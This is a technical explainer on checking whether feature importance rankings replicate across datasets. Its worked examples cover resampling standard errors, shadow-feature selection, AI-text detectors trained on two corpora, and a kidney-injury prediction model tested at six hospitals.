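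For a whole model, *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* separates the same two causes with two benchmarks. The first is the AUC the model would have in the new population if it were correct there, and the second is the AUC after refitting on the new data. If the original model's AUC in the new population falls well below the first benchmark, the model fits that population poorly. If its AUC is lower than in the original data but matches the first benchmark, the new patients are more alike and harder to rank.

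Correlation between features can also change their importance scores. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) considers two features that each have a correlation t with the outcome and a correlation c with each other, when all variances are 1. Each has an importance of 2 × (t/(1 + c))². With t = 0.5, each scores 0.50 in a data set where c is 0 and 0.22 in one where c is 0.5. A third feature that is independent of the other two and has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome scores 0.32 in both. It would therefore rank last in the first data set and first in the second, even though each feature alone predicts the outcome equally well in both.

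### Standard errors that allow for retraining

Where does a standard error such as 0.02 come from? To include the effect of the training sample, which repeated shuffling leaves out, the analyst trains the model k times on different random subsets, averages the shuffles within each model, and looks at how much the k scores vary. Golchian and Wright use this formula:

variance of the average score = (1/k + n_test/n_train) × variance of the k scores

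The usual rule has only the 1/k term, which assumes that the k scores are independent. But the subsets come from one data set and share many rows, so the scores vary less than they would across new samples. The term n_test/n_train, the number of held-out rows divided by the number of training rows, compensates for this.

With 15 trainings on 90% of the rows, the factor is 1/15 + 1/9 = 0.178, compared with 1/15 = 0.067 under the familiar rule. If the 15 scores have a standard deviation of 0.047, the corrected standard error is 0.020 and the uncorrected one is 0.012. Using the uncorrected error would make the difference in the worked example look much more certain than it is, at 5.2 standard errors instead of 3.2. Golchian and Wright build 95% confidence intervals with the t-distribution, which for 15 trainings extend about 2.14 standard errors either side of the mean. That gives 0.08 to 0.16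 for A and −0.01 to 0.07 for B.

In 1,000 repeated simulations, 95% intervals without the correction contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The correction helps but is not exact, because its assumptions often fail. Burk and colleagues pass on two recommendations for this method, either 10 to 15 trainings or 25 trainings that each use 90% of the rows. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) lists model selection as another source of uncertainty, and accounting for it requires repeating the tuning in every round as well.

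If 15 models trained on A are all scored on the same rows of B, the results show how much the scores vary with training, but not how much they depend on those rows. Drawing new held-out rows from B in each round accounts for some of the uncertainty from the choice of rows.

### Shadow features

There is no point in comparing the importance of a feature that matters in neither data set, so it helps to know how high a useless feature can score. A shadow feature is a shuffled copy of a real one, added to the table before training, much like the shuffled versions in the method of Nembrini and colleagues. *ShadowVIMP* (Müller, Hornung and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boruta, a popular feature-selection program, uses such copies.

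1. Shuffle each column separately and add the copies to the table.
2. Train a random forest and compute the permutation importance of every real and shadow feature.
3. Give a real feature a "hit" if it scores higher than the best shadow.
4. Repeat with fresh copies, and keep the features that get hits in significantly more than half of the rounds.

Boruta can go wrong for two reasons explained in earlier sections. First, useless features that correlate with each other score slightly higher than independent ones, and shuffling each column separately breaks the correlations among the shadows, so useless features can outscore them. On the twelve-feature simulation with no signal, Boruta selected at least one useless feature in 63 of 100 tables. Second, the best shadow is likely to be one with many values, which makes it too hard for other features to beat. On tables with the 30/70 design of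 Strobl and colleagues, Boruta found the informative X2 in 47% of cases.

ShadowVIMP shuffles whole rows, so the shadows keep the correlations among the real features. It then compares each feature with its own shadow, either directly or after putting all the scores on a common scale. It selected X2 in 96% of tables. In the simulation with no signal, it selected each useless feature about 5.6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. After a correction for testing twelve features, it selected at least one useless feature in only 5 of 100 tables.

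The correction matters because testing many features produces false alarms. With 100 useless features and a threshold of 5%, about five will pass. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false selection, while the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false ones among those selected. Burk and colleagues recommend the stricter kind for confirming a finding and the looser kind for exploring. In data on 333 people, some with cognitive impairment, Müller and colleagues' program selected 60 of 130 measurements without correction, 46 with Benjamini–Hochberg and 16 with Holm. Comparing importance in two data sets also needs a correction, since it tests every feature.

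Outscoring a shadow is evidence that a feature predicts the outcome in that data set, but a dataset artefact can easily do that too. The test also shares a weakness with ordinary shuffling. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* proves that, in linear models, a useless feature correlated with other features keeps a nonzero permutation score however many held-out rows there are. More test data can therefore make a false positive look more certain.

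### Comparing whole rankings

Analysts often reduce the comparison to one number, usually Spearman's rank correlation. With p features, and d for the difference between a feature's two ranks, it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (p × (p² − 1))

Suppose five features rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in data set A and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in data set B. The squared rank differences add up to 4, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.8. The other common measure, the share of features that appear in both top-k lists, depends heavily on k. For these rankings it is 0% for k = 1, 100% for k = 2 and k = 3, and 75% for k = 4.

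Spearman's correlation gives the bottom of the ranking as much weight as the top. If five useful features lead both rankings in the same order and 95 useless ones follow in random order, the correlation is only about 0.14. Dropping features that don't beat their shadows in either data set reduces this problem. The correlation is also less useful for very short rankings. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that it is undefined for a model with one feature, and with two it shows only whether their order is the same.

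Top-k lists can make data sets look more different than they are. Angelakis ranked genes by the strength of evidence that their activity differed between tumour and normal tissue. When he compared the first data set for each cancer with the two others, the top 25 lists shared between 0% and 28% of their genes. Yet across all genes, the sizes of the differences correlated at 0.41 to 0.73. Thousands of genes had similarly strong evidence, so small changes could push a gene out of the top 25.

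Longer lists overlap more, partly by chance. Two random lists of 1,000 from the 7,701 genes in the breast cancer data would share 13%, but the real lists shared about 42%. For pancreatic cancer, with 18,034 genes, random lists of that length would share 5.5%, but the real lists shared 13.6% and 19.8%.

Lists defined by a significance threshold have a similar problem because they grow with the amount of data. Using the same rules, Angelakis found 5,796 significant genes in the breast cancer data set with 148 patients and 1,724 in the one with 43.

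Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, attach a confidence interval to each feature's rank. They test every pair of features for a difference in importance and correct for the number of tests. A feature's best possible rank is one plus the number of features that score significantly higher, and its worst possible rank is the total number of features minus the number that score significantly lower. A top-three list then contains every feature that could be in the top three, so it may list five or six. In their example of an XGBoost model that predicts bicycle rentals, computing SHAP importance on different samples of 50 rows gave one ranking 69.4% of the time and another 29.1%. Month and working day were among the features that changed places. The intervals apply to a single trained model, so they don't include the added uncertainty from retraining.

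*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) presents tests for the randomness in calculating importance scores. The tests check whether the scores use enough random samples to determine which features are in the top K and in what order.

### The ceiling on agreement

A correlation of 0.6 between the rankings from A and B means little until the analyst knows how well rankings from different samples of A agree with each other. Two different data sets can't be expected to agree better than two samples from one. On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, the order of some features can reverse with a new random seed, so data from a second hospital couldn't confirm it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared the SHAP rankings of 50 models and found that "worst" perimeter and "worst" area changed places 48% of the time, and mean radius and mean perimeter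 28% of the time.

We can estimate the ceiling by splitting A randomly in half, training a model and scoring the features on each half, and correlating the two rankings. We do the same for B. We then correlate the rankings from a half of A and a half of B, so that all the comparisons use samples of similar size, and repeat the whole procedure with new random splits. Suppose the halves of A agree at 0.75 and those of B at 0.70. An agreement of 0.68 between A and B is then about as high as it could be, while 0.30 would point to a real difference between the data sets. The same method works for a single feature if we use the difference between its scores instead of the correlation.

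Ordinary cross-validation sets too high a ceiling for agreement between rankings. With five folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their rows, and that overlap alone makes their rankings more similar. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), a study of models that predict students' answers, gives this warning about its own cross-fold agreement. Rows from the same person also need to stay in the same half.

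A ranking that is stable within A still needs to be tested on B. For each cancer, Angelakis split the first data set into two halves by patient and kept the genes that were significant in both halves, with the same direction. A larger share of these genes held up in the other data sets than of the full original list. But an equally long list from the top of the ranking on all the patients did about as well, so the improvement came mostly from keeping fewer genes with stronger evidence.

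### Leave-one-dataset-out validation

With more than two data sets, the four cells become a larger table, with one row for each training set and one column for each test set. *Cross-cohort gut microbiome associations with immune checkpoint inhibitor response in advanced melanoma* used this design to predict which patients respond to a cancer treatment. It also used leave-one-dataset-out validation, which trains on all the data sets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each data set. Feature selection and tuning must be redone in each round to avoid leakage.

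The pooled model can be more accurate because it trains on more varied cases. Testing it on the omitted data set shows whether its prediction rule works on data it has never seen. Unlike the full table, this test doesn't show which pair of data sets differs. Computing permutation importance on each omitted data set shows whether the pooled model depends on the same features everywhere. Similar split importance across rounds is weak evidence that a feature matters equally in every data set, because the training pools overlap. With four data sets, for example, any two pools share two of them.

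One large data set can also dominate the importance scores. *Exploratory integrative machine learning analysis of miRNA datasets* used small RNA molecules to distinguish oral cancer from normal tissue in four data sets, training on three and testing on the fourth in each round. The AUC on the omitted data set ranged from 0.54 to 0.88. The Cancer Genome Atlas supplied 315 of the 399 samples, so omitting it left only 84 for training. The model's AUC on the atlas was still 0.81, but it detected only 15% of the cancers. In the other three rounds, most of the training samples came from the atlas, so the importance scores would mostly reflect the atlas.

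A study can also score features on how consistent they are across data sets. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) ranks groups of genes that predict death from sepsis. Its index is higher for groups that resampling selects repeatedly, that point in the same direction in each data set, and that behave similarly on outside data. Some of the strongest predictors in a single data set ranked lower because they did not reproduce elsewhere.

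### What agreement cannot rule out

Feature importance can agree perfectly across two data sets because both contain the same artefact, which was also the weakness of Poore and colleagues' test on two halves of the cancer atlas. Separate studies can share an artefact too if, for example, both processed their patients' samples before the healthy samples. Computing the features identically makes the comparison fair, but it can also introduce the same processing error into both data sets. Repeating the analysis from the raw data with different software is a useful check.

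The importance method can also make the same error in both data sets. Split importance, for example, favors columns with many values. Or an unmeasured cause may affect both populations. In the hospital example of Strobl and colleagues, complication rates would predict deaths in every region if severely ill patients always went to the same kinds of hospital. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) calculates how far a feature's importance could move if the data omit such a cause, and reports a range instead of a single score. The range depends on an assumed limit on how much the missing cause changes the data, and that limit can't be estimated from the data.

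## Detectors of AI-written text on two corpora

A detector of AI-written text estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Schools use detectors to check assignments, and a false alarm can get a student accused of cheating. One way to build a detector is to turn each text into a row of measurements, such as average sentence length or variety of words, and train a classifier on the resulting table. Readers can easily mistake the classifier's importance scores for a description of how language models write.

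Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, tried this on two corpora (collections of texts) and got a different description from each. Both corpora come from detection contests. PAN CLEF (PAN) has 23,707 training texts, mostly essays, news and fiction. According to PAN (2025), the organisers told the language models to mimic a particular human author. COLING has 610,767 English training texts from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific abstracts. Its human texts average 260 words, compared with 695 in PAN.

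Pudasaini and colleagues computed 38 linguistic features for every text. For each corpus, they then repeatedly dropped the weakest feature until 30 remained. They trained four classifiers on these features: a random forest, XGBoost, logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a boundary as far as possible from both.

### Scores within and between the corpora

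The study reports F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that a machine really wrote, with recall, the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. The last row is the score of a detector that flags every text, calculated from the number of human and AI texts in each test set.

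| Classifier | Trained on PAN, tested on PAN | Trained on PAN, tested on COLING | Trained on COLING, tested on COLING | Trained on COLING, tested on PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 96.94 | 67.23 | 78.53 | 78.56 |
| Random forest | 95.82 | 74.86 | 80.25 | 79.95 |
| Logistic regression | 95.48 | 76.53 | 75.50 | 82.84 |
| SVM | 97.34 | 76.59 | 76.79 | 78.05 |
| Flag every text | 78.4 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 78.4 |

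XGBoost's F1 fell from 96.94 to 67.23 when a detector trained on PAN was tested on COLING, but it did not fall in the reverse direction. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that training on the more varied corpus produces detectors that transfer better.

The move between corpora accounts for 11.3 of the 29.7 lost points. The other 18.4 remain after retraining, since an XGBoost model trained on COLING itself reaches only 78.53 there. The reverse direction also looks less mild when models are compared on the same texts, as in the four-cell test. On PAN, the model trained on COLING scores 18.4 points below the model trained on PAN.

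The last row of the table shows a bigger problem. About 64% of the PAN test texts and 63% of the COLING ones are machine-written, so flagging every text as AI-written gives a fairly high F1. All four PAN-trained models score below that baseline on COLING, and two of the COLING-trained models score below it on their own corpus. A model can score below the baseline and still distinguish AI from human text to some extent, because flagging everything has perfect recall. But F1 alone gives little evidence that these models detect anything.

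Pudasaini and colleagues also counted the errors of the best COLING model, the random forest, on 10,000 texts. It flagged 98% of the AI texts as AI, but also 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts (74%). The forest trained and tested on PAN flagged 11% of the human texts.

The COLING contest ranked teams by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025, *GenAI Content Detection Task 1*). From the error counts, the forest's F1 is about 81 for AI texts and 40 for human texts, so its macro-F1 is about 60. The organisers' baseline was RoBERTa, a neural language model that they fine-tuned for the task. It scored 95.9 on the development set, which came from the same sources as the training data, and 73.4 on the official test set, which had new sources.

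Of the forest's 10,000 texts, 62.8% are machine-written, compared with 62.4% of the development set and 53.1% of the official test set. The sample therefore probably came from the development set. If so, RoBERTa classified these texts accurately, and COLING is hard mainly for classifiers that use only 30 summary measurements of each text.

The study also concludes that linear models transfer better than tree ensembles. This holds from PAN to COLING, where XGBoost and the random forest came last. From COLING to PAN, logistic regression came first, but the SVM came last, behind both tree ensembles. The SVM may not be linear, since the study abbreviates it as SVC, and scikit-learn's SVC uses a curved boundary by default.

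The researchers next tested the detectors on texts from language models released after both corpora. All of these texts were machine-written, so the only possible error was to label one as human-written.

| Share of AI texts missed | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM trained on PAN | 0.4% | 0.8% | 23.3% |
| Forest trained on COLING | 18.4% | 3.5% | 3.4% |

Pudasaini and colleagues see these swings as a sign that the detectors have no stable signature of machine writing to rely on. That is plausible, but low miss rates mean little when the forest also flags three quarters of human texts as machine-written.

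Their results on a third corpus, Ghostbuster, suggest the opposite. It contains student essays, news and creative writing, and they used it only for testing. The SVM trained on PAN had an average F1 of 64.0 there, below the 80 that flagging every text would score, but a combination of all four PAN-trained classifiers reached 94.61. The PAN features therefore carried over to some extent to outside texts, at least to texts of similar kinds.

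### Paragraph count as a formatting artefact

Pudasaini and colleagues ranked the features by SHAP values to find out what the models relied on. In PAN, the top feature was part-of-speech diversity, a measure of how varied a text's mix of nouns, verbs and other word types is. In COLING, the top two were the number of paragraphs and the gzip ratio, which is the text's compressed size divided by its original size. A low ratio means the text is repetitive.

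The study counts a paragraph wherever a line break separates two pieces of text. The table gives the results for the 10,000 COLING texts.

| Author and verdict | Texts | Median paragraphs | Mean paragraphs | Median words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, correctly flagged | 6,141 | 1 | 5.4 | 198 |
| Human, wrongly flagged | 2,753 | 1 | 4.1 | 171 |
| Human, correctly passed | 967 | 17 | 24.7 | 212 |
| AI, missed | 139 | 3 | 13.2 | 183 |

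The forest mostly recognises human writing when the text has many line breaks. It classifies a person's single block of text as AI-written, and an AI text with many breaks has a better chance of being classified as human.

The correctly passed human texts average 421 words and 24.7 paragraphs, or about 17 words per paragraph. Many of these paragraphs are probably just lines, because some sources save a line break at the end of every printed line. If so, paragraph count partly reflects how the file was stored. Pasting an essay into a web form that strips line breaks would change its paragraph count without changing a word. As with the normalised zeros in the cancer study, the pattern would still predict well on held-out texts from the same corpus, because they share it.

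The medians exaggerate how well paragraph count separates the two kinds of author, though, because the forest's own classifications created the four groups. A median of 1 means that at least half of a group has a single paragraph, so at least 37% of all the human texts have only one paragraph, compared with at least 49% of the AI texts. The difference in the corpus is real but modest, and the forest's use of it leads to thousands of false alarms.

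The gzip ratio has a similar weakness. Its mean is 0.535 for correctly flagged AI texts and 0.628 for correctly passed human texts, but the medians are nearly equal, at 0.510 and 0.518. A minority of texts with very high ratios must therefore produce most of the gap between the means. These are probably short texts, which contain little repetition to compress. Gzip also adds about 18 bytes to any file, which matters for a text of 80 characters. The most common length among the missed AI texts was 14 words. Pudasaini and colleagues likewise conclude that the ratio reflects text length and subject as well as writing style, and recommend that detectors refuse texts below a minimum length.

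### A feature that may have two definitions

The top feature in PAN has a stranger problem. Pudasaini and colleagues define part-of-speech diversity as the entropy of a text's word types, and they report these averages:

| Corpus | Human texts | AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| PAN | 2.32 | 2.19 |
| COLING | 11.99 | 11.97 |
| Ghostbuster | 13.09 | 12.67 |

Entropy over k categories is at most log₂ k bits. The software in the study sorts words into 17 main types, or about 50 finer ones, so the maximum is 4.1 or 5.6 bits. An entropy of 12 would need at least 2¹² = 4,096 types. The PAN values are consistent with entropy, but the COLING and Ghostbuster values would make sense as a count of how many of these types appear in a text, since a text of a few hundred words might well use 12 or 13 of the 17.

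The averages for word entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses its different words, also look inconsistent. Longer texts normally have higher word entropy because they use more different words, yet the human texts average 5.05 in PAN and 5.90 in COLING, where they are much shorter. If the PAN figures were computed with natural logarithms and the COLING figures with base 2, the PAN average becomes 5.05 / 0.693 = 7.3 bits, which is higher than the COLING average, as expected.

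Pudasaini and colleagues state that they computed every feature consistently, so the error may be only in their table of averages. If the classifiers also used the mismatched values, that would explain much of the failed transfer. A tree trained on PAN would split part-of-speech diversity near 2.25, and every COLING text would go down the same branch. A linear model would receive a value about five times too large and could label nearly every text the same way. When trained on PAN and tested on COLING, logistic regression and the SVM scored within a point of what they would have scored by flagging every text, although other explanations fit that result too.

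### What the change in ranking can show

The study argues that if detectors recognised something inherent in machine writing, the same features would matter in both corpora. The feature rankings barely overlap, so it concludes that the detectors learn characteristics of each corpus instead. The paragraph counts support this conclusion for one feature, but for the others the rankings are weaker evidence than they appear.

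SHAP values, unlike permutation importance, are calculated without the true outcomes, so paragraph count could rank first in the COLING forest even if it worsened predictions as often as it improved them. The comparison also covers only two of the four pairings of model and corpus, since each ranking describes a model on its own corpus. Showing that part-of-speech diversity causes the PAN model's failures on COLING would require that model's scores on COLING texts.

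It is also unclear how much the rankings would differ by chance. Many of the 30 features carry similar information, such as the counts of characters, words and unique words, or the variety of two-, three- and four-word sequences of word types. Importance can shift between such features from one training run to the next. Pudasaini and colleagues chose the 30 features separately for each corpus, so a useful feature could be missing from one list because a near-copy took its place. They also did not compare rankings from two halves of the same corpus.

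### Lexical richness in larger comparisons

Other researchers have looked for features that matter in every setting, and they often name vocabulary variety. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, used 284 features, 30 language models and 10 kinds of text. The language models were given the first 30 words of a human text and continued it. The researchers trained a linear SVM on all the features, then removed one group at a time and retrained it.

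They did this in two settings. In the mixed setting, training and test texts came from the same range of sources. In the other, the test texts came from four new kinds of source, and GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 generated the AI texts among them. The table shows macro-F1 for some of the groups.

| Group removed | Number of features | Mixed setting | New sources and generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.2 | 81.1 |
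| Lexical richness | 3 | 68.9 | 57.5 |
| Parts of speech | 18 | 82.1 | 79.9 |
| Information measures | 2 | 81.7 | 82.8 |
| Word forms | 58 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| Psycholinguistic ratings | 77 | 82.9 | 83.4 |

Removing the three measures of lexical richness lowered the score by 14.3 points in the mixed setting and by 23.6 on the new sources. Removing any other group lowered it by at most 1.5 points. Several groups made predictions on new sources worse, and a classifier that used only lexical richness scored 89.4 there, well above the 81.1 for all 284 features. Pudasaini and colleagues also describe extra features that help on familiar texts and hurt on unfamiliar ones, but here the three measures of lexical richness remained useful on new sources.

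The size of the effect still depends on the source. When El Attar and colleagues held out one kind of text at a time, removing lexical richness lowered performance by from 2.0 points on texts based on Wikipedia passages to 27.8 points on news. When they trained and tested within a single family of language models, removing lexical richness slightly improved performance for OpenAI's models and lowered it by 9.5 points for Google's older FLAN-T5 family.

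A group of features can be informative and still score low if other features carry the same information. The remaining 207 features may duplicate much of the information in the 77 psycholinguistic ratings.

*Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (2026), a replication of an earlier detector, reports a similar result for a random forest. When the forest used only linguistic features, removing lexical diversity worsened its predictions most consistently. Removing the groups for sentence structure, repetition or punctuation sometimes improved them. The final forest also received ready-made probability features. Grouped permutation importance showed that it relied mainly on those, and that lexical diversity was the only added linguistic group that stayed consistently informative.

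Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured how stable feature importance is across conditions. They used 14 features and about 45,000 texts by people and eight language models, in five kinds of writing. They trained logistic regressions under 14 conditions: all the texts together, each kind of writing, and each language model. To score a feature, they shuffled it in the training data and retrained. Its stability score is its average importance over the 14 conditions divided by the standard deviation.

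Lexical diversity was among the five most important features in 13 conditions and entropy in 12, and these two also had the highest stability scores. Burstiness, which measures how unevenly words recur, ranked third when the researchers trained on the pooled data, but its importance varied much more between conditions. A ranking from the pooled data alone would have placed it close to the two stable features.

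The 14 conditions overlap, which makes the features look more stable than they would in separate studies. The pooled condition contains all the others, and the conditions for the eight language models draw on the same human texts. Shan and colleagues also trained a new classifier for every condition, so the results show that lexical diversity is useful when a classifier is trained on the same kind of text. A detector applied to new texts without retraining also needs higher lexical diversity to indicate the same class, human or AI, in those texts.

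The averages of Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that it may not. The type-token ratio, a common measure of lexical diversity, is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

| Corpus | Human texts | AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| PAN | 0.555 | 0.590 |
| COLING | 0.626 | 0.608 |
| Ghostbuster | 0.494 | 0.494 |

AI texts have a more varied vocabulary than human texts in PAN but a less varied one in COLING. Differences in length could account for some of this, because common words recur and the ratio of distinct words to total words falls as texts get longer. Shan and colleagues found higher lexical diversity in AI texts, by two standard deviations on average. The feature could have a high importance score whether AI texts are more or less varied than human ones.

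Agreement between these studies is also less independent than it looks, because their data overlap. COLING's training data merge three older corpora. One of them, MAGE, supplies nearly half the texts and is also the basis of El Attar and colleagues' benchmark. Another extends M4, the source of most of the human texts in Shan and colleagues' study. Quirks from collecting or cleaning those texts could therefore appear in all three studies.

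Even a stable feature may help detect only one way of using AI. Shan and colleagues asked three language models to edit human texts instead of writing new ones, and analysed 273,420 results. Editing raised lexical diversity only slightly and lowered entropy, whereas fully generated texts had more of both. Lexical density, the share of words that carry content, was the strongest sign of editing but had contributed little to detecting generated text.

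### Features tied to a platform or a generator

Features specific to one source are easiest to see on social media. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, asked nine language models to reply to posts in the style of real users, and trained random forests to tell the replies from human ones. A toxicity score ranked near the top on all three platforms, as did the entropy of the words used. The other leading features differed:

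| Platform | Other leading features |
|---|---|
| X | Number of hashtags, number of emoji |
| Bluesky | Number of words, average word length |
| Reddit | Number of words, average word length |

Hashtags can hardly separate people from machines on a platform where few people use them, so this difference in ranking reflects the platforms more than the generators. The importance of word count may come from the set-up, because the researchers had told the language models to answer in one sentence. If the scores are the forest's built-in split importance, they are also biased towards features that take many values, such as toxicity and entropy. Emoji and hashtag counts take few values, so that bias is unlikely to explain their high rank on X.

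Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, removed artefacts such as section titles, bullet points and stock openings like "Certainly!" from 504,000 AI texts before training, and asked the language models to match the length of the human texts. Their fine-tuned neural detectors still did much worse on unfamiliar prompts, generators and subjects. The researchers then tested whether shifts in 80 linguistic features between the training and test texts correlated with changes in accuracy. Some features, including use of the passive voice and the share of short sentences, had correlations above 0.7 in particular settings, but none explained the results in every setting.

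Better features can make tree ensembles transfer well. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained detectors on one of two collections of answers to questions, ELI5 and HC3, and tested them on the other. A random forest with basic linguistic features, trained on ELI5, had an AUC of only 0.634 on HC3. XGBoost reached 0.904 with a larger feature set, which included the density of connecting words and of phrases typical of AI, and the variation in how predictable each sentence is. It also beat logistic regression in every test, contrary to the idea that linear models transfer best. The random forest and XGBoost differed in both algorithm and features, so comparing them can't show how much each contributed.

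In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) searched for general features inside a language model instead of defining them by hand. They ran the COLING texts through Google's small model Gemma-2-2b and used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of separate signals. They then used XGBoost to classify the texts from these signals, and used its importance scores to help choose which signals to study.

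A few signals worked across most subjects and generators. The researchers interpret one as responding to needless complexity and another as responding to assertive claims. Others worked in only one setting, including one for overcomplicated syntax in scientific abstracts and one for speculative links in Reddit posts. These interpretations are uncertain, since a public catalogue describes the signal for assertive claims as a detector of words about diabetes. The researchers added up each signal over all the words of a text, so its value tends to grow with the text's length.

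The two general signals did worse than random guessing on texts from older language models, such as FLAN-T5.

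## A kidney injury model in six health systems

A column in hospital records can reflect how the hospital works as much as the patient's condition. In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained a gradient boosting model in one US health system and tested it in five others. The model predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that affects 10% to 15% of hospital patients. Doctors recognise it by a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A level 1.5 times the patient's baseline counts as an injury, and twice the baseline counts as a moderate one.

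For each day of a hospital stay, the model estimates the patient's risk of kidney injury over the next 48 hours. The training data came from 153,821 stays at the University of Kansas Medical Center between 2010 and 2018. Each row describes one patient on one day and includes laboratory results, vital signs, diagnoses, procedures and the number of days the patient has received each drug.

Only 1,933 (5%) of the 38,920 variables in the Kansas data were present at all six sites, even though the health systems store their records in a common format meant to make them comparable. The format specifies which lists of codes hospitals should use, but those lists describe the same drug or test at several levels of detail. One hospital may record a drug by its ingredient and another by its brand and strength, so the same drug becomes two different variables.

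### Scores at home and elsewhere

Song and colleagues measured performance by AUROC (also called AUC), where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. For moderate-to-severe injury, the Kansas model scored 0.81 on Kansas patients admitted after the training period and between 0.68 and 0.80 at the other five sites.

The researchers also trained a new model at each site. The largest gain they describe was for injury of any severity at Site 5, where the Kansas model scored 0.71 and the new model 0.83. The Kansas model had scored 0.76 on this task in Kansas, so its drop at Site 5 accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.12 gain. The other 0.07 is the difference between the new model's score at Site 5 and the Kansas model's score in Kansas. Site 5's patients may be easier to rank, or its records may contain useful variables that were not in the Kansas model's training data.

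AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. A hospital also needs the predicted risks to be calibrated, so that about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% develop the injury. The transported model's calibration at Site 5 was not significantly worse than the refitted model's. A hospital that looked only at calibration might therefore have kept the Kansas model when AUROC would have led it to replace the model.

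### Which features mattered at which sites

Song and colleagues ranked the features of all six models by gain, a form of split importance, and plotted every feature that reached the top 100 in at least one model. The vertical axis shows the share of the six models in which the feature reached the top 100. The horizontal axis shows how high the feature typically ranked, using the score exp(−rank/100). First place scores 0.99, tenth place 0.90 and hundredth place 0.37, so moving one place changes the score more near the top of the list than far down it. The colour of each dot shows how much the feature's rank varied across sites.

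| Where the feature was important | Examples |
|---|---|
| All six sites | Creatinine, age, height, body mass index, haemoglobin, INR (a measure of how slowly blood clots) |
| Most sites | Blood pressure, bilirubin, chloride, potassium, phosphate |
| Two sites | Prothrombin time, carbon dioxide, albumin by one laboratory method, the level of the antibiotic vancomycin in the blood |
| One site | One code for injected vancomycin, one code for the antibiotic piperacillin-tazobactam, anion gap, osmolality |

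Some features in the lower rows carry much the same information as features in the upper rows. Laboratories calculate INR from prothrombin time, and the anion gap from sodium, chloride and carbon dioxide. Three codes for glucose tests were each important at only one or two sites. Two sites can rank such overlapping features differently even if their patients are alike.

The features that matter everywhere are all measurements with many distinct values, which is the kind that split importance favours. This may help to explain the high rank of height. Nor does a high rank everywhere mean that a feature has the same effect everywhere. When Song and colleagues trained models without creatinine and a related blood test, low haemoglobin went with a higher risk in Kansas and a lower risk at Site 4, and haemoglobin had no significant effect at the other four sites. (Their discussion gives the two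 directions the other way round, but they also report that patients with moderate-to-severe injury had higher haemoglobin at Site 4 than in Kansas, which fits the first version.)

### Features that record care

Unlike creatinine and haemoglobin, which are measurements of the patient's body, a chest X-ray in the record reflects a doctor's decision. In the Kansas model, having had a chest X-ray multiplied the odds of moderate-to-severe kidney injury by about 1.3. The X-ray itself is very unlikely to harm the kidneys. Song and colleagues suggest it indicates how ill the patient is, because patients who had one were also more likely to be in intensive care, be on a breathing tube or have pneumonia.

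This signal depends on how local doctors use X-rays. It identifies sicker patients where doctors X-ray only those who seem seriously ill. If a model trained in such a hospital is moved to one that X-rays everyone on admission, the feature no longer distinguishes between patients, and the model would overestimate the risk of many of them. The study also took procedures from billing codes because the common format did not include the orders that doctors enter in real time. In daily use, those codes might not be available when the model has to make a prediction.

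Vancomycin is harder to interpret because it can damage the kidneys and doctors also give it for serious infections. In the Kansas model, receiving it multiplied the predicted odds of injury by at least 1.8. The feature was one specific code for injected vancomycin, and it ranked second in importance. None of the other five sites used that code, so the transported model treated every patient there as if they had never received the drug.

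The vancomycin blood test was important at two sites, which suggests that the drug is a risk factor outside Kansas too, although a reader of the rankings could conclude that it is a risk factor only there. Hospitals run this test on patients who are taking vancomycin, so it probably carried the information that the drug code carried in Kansas.

A related problem affects models that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals use a sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital record software. The first version used antibiotic prescriptions as a feature. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could look accurate by flagging patients whose doctors were already concerned. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second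 version, a gradient-boosted model, at four health systems. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90 when the study counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

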